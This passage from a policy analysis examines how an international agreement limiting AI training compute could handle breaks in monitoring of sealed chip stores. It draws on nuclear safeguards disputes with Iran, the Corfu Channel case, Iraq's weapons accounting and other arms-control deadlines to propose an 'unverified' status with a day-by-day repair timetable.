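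It is hard to decide how long these measures should last. In ordinary times a secret model would be out of date within a year or two, but under an agreement that halts progress it could stay ahead of everyone else's for much longer. But a host that can never clear its record has little reason to keep cooperating. A fixed review every year or two would let the parties relax the measures as evidence came in, though they would have to be patient. The IAEA did not conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities until its statement for 2010, 19 years after the country's safeguards agreement.

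## Who must prove what after a break, and how long is there to repair it?

A register can record a 30-day gap without blaming anyone, but the other parties still have to decide how to treat the host. Arguments about this often run three questions together:

- Who has to produce evidence?
- Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive?
- What follows for the loser?

"Burden of proof" can refer to either of the first two questions, which is one reason for the confusion. An agreement can answer each question separately. For example, it could require a host to hand over its logs without treating the host as guilty if the logs are inconclusive. Inconclusive evidence could justify guarding the chips more closely without justifying sanctions.

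### How nuclear safeguards divide the burden

Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the state has to produce the evidence by declaring its nuclear material and giving inspectors access to check it. Article 68 requires the state to send a special report "without delay" if an unusual incident makes it think it may have lost more than a set amount of material. The state must also report if containment has changed so much that someone could have removed material without permission, for example through a hole in a warehouse wall, even if it believes nothing is missing.

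Under Article 19, the IAEA's Board may report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted material. It doesn't have to prove a diversion. Before acting, the Board must consider how much assurance safeguards have given so far and offer the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The state therefore bears the risk of inconclusive evidence, though a referral to the Security Council, a political body, is not a finding of diversion.

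The Board made a "not able to verify" finding on 12 June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). That finding describes what inspectors don't know. The same resolution separately found Iran in non-compliance, meaning that it had broken a duty, for failing to cooperate over undeclared sites.

The agency's Statute lets the Board cut off technical assistance if a state doesn't correct a violation "within a reasonable time", but doesn't specify how many days that is. The Board can also recommend that the General Conference, in which all members vote, suspend the state's rights. The Board waited 15 months before it referred Iran to the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would probably block any action, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran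 to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

### Iran's case and the reply

Iran accepts that the IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge but denies that it should be held responsible for the loss. Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reports Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, as saying that the agency reverses cause and effect by assigning responsibility "to the victim rather than to the aggressors". According to TRT Haber's *İran, nükleer denetimlerin durma nedenini ABD ve İsrail saldırılarına bağladı*, he also said that before the attacks the agency knew what had become of Iran's nuclear material down to the last gram. That is nearly true of the declared uranium, but it does not address the findings that the Board adopted on 12 June, the day before the bombing began.

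Iran also has a legal argument. In February 2026 it told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In a note to the Board in September, published by Tabnak, Iran said that the safeguards agreement contains no rules for wartime, citing the records of Committee 22, the IAEA committee that drafted the model for such agreements. It argued that war can halt an agreement in practice even while its terms remain formally in force, and that the "unusual incident" in Article 68 was never meant to cover attacks on this scale. It also said that the agency can't withdraw its own inspectors as a safety measure and then expect Iran to carry on as normal.

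Iran's note of November 2026 says that it has not suspended its obligations but can't carry them out normally until the threats end for good. Najafi said that Iran has a legal right to suspend its obligations and has not yet used it, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* from Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah. Iran's 2025 law did suspend cooperation with the agency, and Iran called it "a legitimate and rational response" to aggression, according to Mehr News' *Iran mission to IAEA issues explanation after agreement*.

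The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that nobody can suspend the agreement "under any circumstances", a position IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi also took in July 2025. In their statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they concede that safety concerns have affected inspections but deny that those concerns still keep inspectors out. According to the Arms Control Association, the British ambassador said in November 2025 that the Board was asking for "no more than what Iran is already legally obligated to provide".

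### Force majeure

General international law supports part of each position. The International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies international law, defined the excuse of force majeure in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is not at fault for breaking an obligation if an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply. The excuse fails if the state helped to cause the situation or had accepted the risk of it. The obligation remains in force, and the state must resume complying as soon as it can.

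Force majeure excuses a state only if performance is absolutely and materially impossible, not if it has merely become more difficult. For that reason, the tribunal in the 1990 *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration refused to apply it to France, which had taken home two agents it had agreed to keep on a Pacific island after they helped sink a Greenpeace ship.

The test applies to each duty separately, and under it Iran has a good excuse for some of the missing access but a poor one for the missing report. Nobody could have inspected Fordow during the bombing, and unexploded bombs or collapsed tunnels might have kept people out for months afterwards. But Iran could have written a report from an office in Tehran. In February 2026 the IAEA even offered to examine the design of the unvisited Isfahan plant at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation instead of at the site.

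Iran's better argument is that reporting where its surviving uranium is would endanger its security. The United States sits on the Board that would receive the report, and Iran complained in its November note that nobody can guarantee such information won't help to plan the next attack. Lawyers would call this a plea of necessity, which requires that breaking the obligation be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. Iran would struggle to show that silence was the only way, because it could have sought to restrict who saw the report.

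The International Law Commission's 2011 articles on treaties in wartime also partly support each side. Under them, armed conflict does not automatically suspend a treaty, but a state defending itself may suspend one so far as the treaty is incompatible with its self-defence. "Under any circumstances" therefore looks too strong as a statement of general law. To use this exception, Iran would have to show that a report on uranium is incompatible with its self-defence.

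A chip host could raise the same objection with more force. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. If either country was the suspected attacker, it would receive the host's report on the surviving chips. An agreement could let the host lodge an encrypted declaration in a third country and immediately give the inspectorate a cryptographic hash of it. The hash would prevent the host from later changing its account to fit what inspectors found, and the encryption would keep the chips' locations unreadable until the parties had agreed on protection for the sites. This would preserve evidence, but inspectors wouldn't know where the chips were in the meantime.

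### Inference when one state controls the evidence

In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself make Albania responsible or shift the burden of proof. But because such control often keeps the victim from getting direct proof, the court allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

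Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and naval experts who visited the coast reported that lookouts there would have noticed anyone laying the mines. The court never decided who had laid them, but it concluded that Albania had known about the minefield and was liable for failing to warn the ships.

Several parts of the judgment carry over to a sealed store:

- A state can't escape a request for an explanation just by answering that it doesn't know what happened. Up to a point, it may have to say what it did to find out.
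- Inferences have to leave no room for reasonable doubt. The 80 per cent probability of tampering in the earlier example would fall well short.
- A refusal to produce evidence doesn't always count against a state. Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal.
- The victim may not simply go and fetch the evidence. Britain had swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure proof, and the court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty.

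A host that controls the store, the logs and the guards should have to explain a break, and inspectors may draw conclusions from what it must have known. They still need strong evidence before they accuse it of diversion. A chip agreement could require less evidence for precautions, an option that a court awarding damages had no reason to consider.

### "Unaccounted for" in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and to give up its banned weapons under international supervision. That summer, Iraq secretly destroyed many weapons without inspectors present and kept poor records. UN inspectors spent years trying to work out what had existed and what had happened to it.

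Hans Blix, by then head of the UN inspectors, described the result to the Security Council in January 2003. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000. That left 6,500 bombs, holding about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, unaccounted for. In February he warned the Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he could not rule it out.

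The United States and Britain invaded in March, after citing such gaps as part of their case that Iraq still had banned weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched afterwards, found old munitions but no militarily significant stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

Requiring Iraq to produce the evidence was reasonable, since only Iraq knew what it had destroyed and it could have invited inspectors to watch. Continuing to inspect while the figures didn't match was also reasonable. The error was to treat a difference between two sets of records as evidence of a stockpile. Iraq may also have been unable to supply the missing proof by 2003, however willing it was, in which case a deadline could not have produced it.

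The draft by Scher and colleagues guards against one version of this problem. Under its rule on scrapped chips, a host that crushes 500 chips without witnesses stays accountable for all 500. The rule is sound for keeping a register, but if the host can't account for the chips five years later, the register shows only that they are unaccounted for, not that they are running in a hidden data centre.

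### Deadlines in other agreements

The table compares how quickly several agreements make a state respond to suspicion.

| Agreement | Time to answer or admit inspectors | If the dispute continues |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 Iran deal | Up to 24 days after a request for access to a suspected undeclared site | UN sanctions could return after about 65 days |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 10 days to clarify a concern; for a challenge inspection, access up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country | The Executive Council can set a deadline for correction, and the members can then suspend a state's rights |
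| New START | At least 32 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country | Talks in a joint commission, or withdrawal on three months' notice |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and 5 days to clarify it; access within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection | More monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions or "Protective Actions" |

The 24 days in the Iran deal had three parts. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access, a commission of the deal's members had 7 days to advise, and Iran had 3 days to carry out the advice. The commission needed five of its eight votes to make a decision, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block one.

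Under the deal, a veto also could not block the return of sanctions. Once a member had complained of serious non-performance, the Security Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, they returned, so a veto helped the complaining side. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. They hold that the sanctions resolutions are back in force, but Iran rejects the process as unlawful. Such a rule can prevent deadlock over the decision, but it does not ensure that everyone accepts the outcome.

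The Chemical Weapons Convention offers an example of a cure period, the time a party has to repair a break or other failure before consequences follow. In July 2020 the convention's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the facilities linked to attacks in 2017. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights. The convention also splits the burden of proof during challenge inspections. An inspected state may limit access to protect secrets, but it must then make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means.

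New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, shows how a party can report uncertainty without alleging a violation. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia blocked their return in 2022. In early 2023 the United States found Russia in breach for refusing inspections. It separately reported that it could not establish whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022, but said this was not a finding of non-compliance with that limit. Russia suspended its participation a few weeks later.

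None of these agreements sets a number of days for repairing a broken seal or a failed camera. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest. Its verification annex requires a state to report immediately any event that may affect monitoring equipment, and to arrange repairs and any interim measures as soon as possible.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no such rule in its first eleven articles, which cover verification and disputes. Article VII requires chips to be switched off when their use is in doubt. That helps in a working data centre, but chips in a sealed store are already meant to be off, and the break stops inspectors from verifying that they are. The draft also presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore don't have to prove a motive, but they would still have to show that the training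 took place.

### Three rules for a broken chip store

A chip agreement could respond to a break in three basic ways. It could presume that the host is complying until inspectors prove otherwise. It could mark the affected chips "unverified" and make no judgement about the host. Or it could presume a violation if the host has not restored verification by a deadline. The table shows how each rule would apply to a store of 1,000 H100s whose cameras and electronic seals have all stopped reporting.

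| | Honest equipment failure | Host that stalls | Attack by a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed compliance | The host carries on as before, but the register may be wrong | The host gains all the time it wants | Nobody has a duty to look for missing chips |
| Unverified | Inspectors recount, and nobody takes the blame | The host can live with the label unless it has a cost | The register is honest, but the host bears some burden for someone else's act |
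| Presumed violation | Harmless if inspectors arrive in time; otherwise an innocent host becomes a violator | The host has to choose before the deadline | The attacker can turn its victim into a violator |

**Presumed compliance** lets a host keep its good standing by staying silent, so a guilty host will stay silent and an honest one has little reason to hand over its logs. The rule appeals to governments because it resembles the presumption of innocence, but that presumption protects people from punishment, and a recount isn't a punishment. The host also controls the site under investigation, which a defendant usually doesn't.

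**Presumed violation** reverses that incentive. An honest host that can clear itself will do so quickly, so silence becomes stronger evidence of a violation. The argument fails when an honest host has no evidence to offer, as was probably the case for Iraq with at least some of its weapons. It is also weaker when the evidence would expose military secrets.

Such cases could be common. At the failure rate used earlier, 200 stores with ten monitoring systems each would have 160 equipment failures a year. If only 2 per cent of those led to breaks that outlasted the deadline through no fault of the host, the rule would produce about three false findings of violation a year. Hosts would soon stop taking such findings seriously, or would leave the agreement.

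**An unverified status** is the most accurate in all three cases, but it can last indefinitely. The IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium for almost 18 months, and applying the label has not been enough to get inspectors back.

The best rule for chips seems to be the neutral status combined with deadlines for particular acts. The host would have to report the break, stop all movement of chips, preserve its records and let inspectors in, each by a set deadline. Missing a deadline for a step it could have taken would itself be a violation, but the inspectorate would never presume that the host had diverted or used the chips. The IAEA's Board similarly found a failure to cooperate separately from the agency's inability to verify, but this rule would add fixed dates.

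The host produces the evidence. If the evidence is inconclusive, the host has to accept precautions, because its chips are the ones that could do harm. Punishment requires either a missed duty or strong proof of diversion. If there was an attack, the host would be excused from any step the attack made impossible, and the attacker, if identified, should pay for the extra inspections. The precautions would still continue, since chips taken during an attack are as useful for training as any others.

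Precautions can amount to punishment. A month without computing power could ruin a company whose data centre had been hit by a missile, so precautions should be no heavier than the risk requires. Precautions on stored chips disrupt little, because nobody was using the chips. At a working data centre, inspectors on site could do the work of the lost cameras while the chips kept running.

### A timetable for 1,000 chips

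In the earlier calculation, a host would need 20 days to remove the chips from this store, install them and complete a forbidden run of 10^23 operations. Evaluating an alarm would take 3 of those days and an effective response 10, which leaves a tolerable gap of 7 days. A timetable for repairing a break has to fit inside the same 20 days.

| Days since the last reliable observation | Step |
|---|---|
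| 1 | The seals and cameras miss their daily report. The host gives notice and freezes all movement. The register marks the chips unverified. |
| 2 | The host hands over a declaration, its logs and its own footage. Officials search every vehicle that leaves the site. |
| 3 | Inspectors arrive, fit new seals and cameras, and start counting. |
| 6 | Inspectors finish the count and a sample test, and report which claims they can restore. |
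| 7 | Last day for access. A host that could have admitted inspectors and hasn't is now in violation. |
| 10 | If inspectors first got in on day 7, they report now. If the host refused, the parties finish considering its explanation. |
| 10–20 | If chips are missing or access is still refused, the parties carry out the agreed response. |
| 20 | Earliest day on which a forbidden run could finish. |

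The searches on day 2 adapt a power that the draft already gives before challenge inspections. The three days for testing are realistic for a store of this size. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 16 false chips among 1,000, inspectors need to test 170. If each test takes an hour and counting each of the 1,000 chips takes a minute, the work takes about 187 hours, or three days for eight inspectors.

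The host's cure period is shorter than the tolerable gap, because the gap starts at the last reliable observation and the host can act only after the alarm:

cure period = tolerable gap − age of the last reliable observation

With daily reports from the seals, the host has 6 days to repair the break. If the store had only metal seals and inspectors last checked them 5 days before discovering the break, the host would have 2 days. A fixed cure period for every store, such as 10 days, would therefore be unsafe. For 10,000 chips, the tolerable gap is about 4 days, which leaves a cure period of 3 days even with daily reports.

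Deadlines borrowed from other agreements mostly fail this test. Under the Iran deal's procedure, inspectors might wait 24 days for access, and the run could be over by then. Syria's 90-day deadline would allow time for several runs. The draft's dispute procedure only just passes. If another party raises a concern on day 1, the host has until day 6 to clarify it. A challenge inspection could then start on day 7 if the Executive Council approved it immediately. For 10,000 chips, day 7 would be about three days too late.

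The Council is the weakest part of that sequence, because it acts by consensus and the host may be a member. The parties could borrow the reversed vote from the Iran deal, so that each step follows automatically unless the Council agrees to stop it. The trigger should be the inspectorate's record of a missed step, not another party's accusation, so that a hostile member can't abuse the process. A mild first measure may not need a vote. Under the draft, the technical body has to approve every transfer of chips, so it could stop approving transfers to and from that host.

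A host that replaces a dead camera on day 2 has ended the gap, but inspectors still have to recheck the chips before the repair is complete. A recheck can't settle whether anyone used the chips during the gap, so the parties should be able to close the case with that question still listed as open in the register. Otherwise an honest host could never complete its repair.

Extensions are safe only if something else makes a forbidden run slower or easier to stop. Suppose the host can't admit inspectors because it fears another air strike. It could meet inspectors at an airport and hand over the 125 boards that connect the chips in its servers, without revealing where the servers are. If inspectors had recorded the boards before storage and the host needed 30 days to replace them, the deadline could be extended by up to 30 days. A promise to cooperate next week adds nothing to the 20 days, so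 it shouldn't justify an extension.

The timetable depends on the 14 days allowed for installing the chips. If the host might have a hidden site ready, the 20 days shrink to 7 and no cure period is short enough. The parties would then need one of the remedies described earlier, such as removing the boards before storage.
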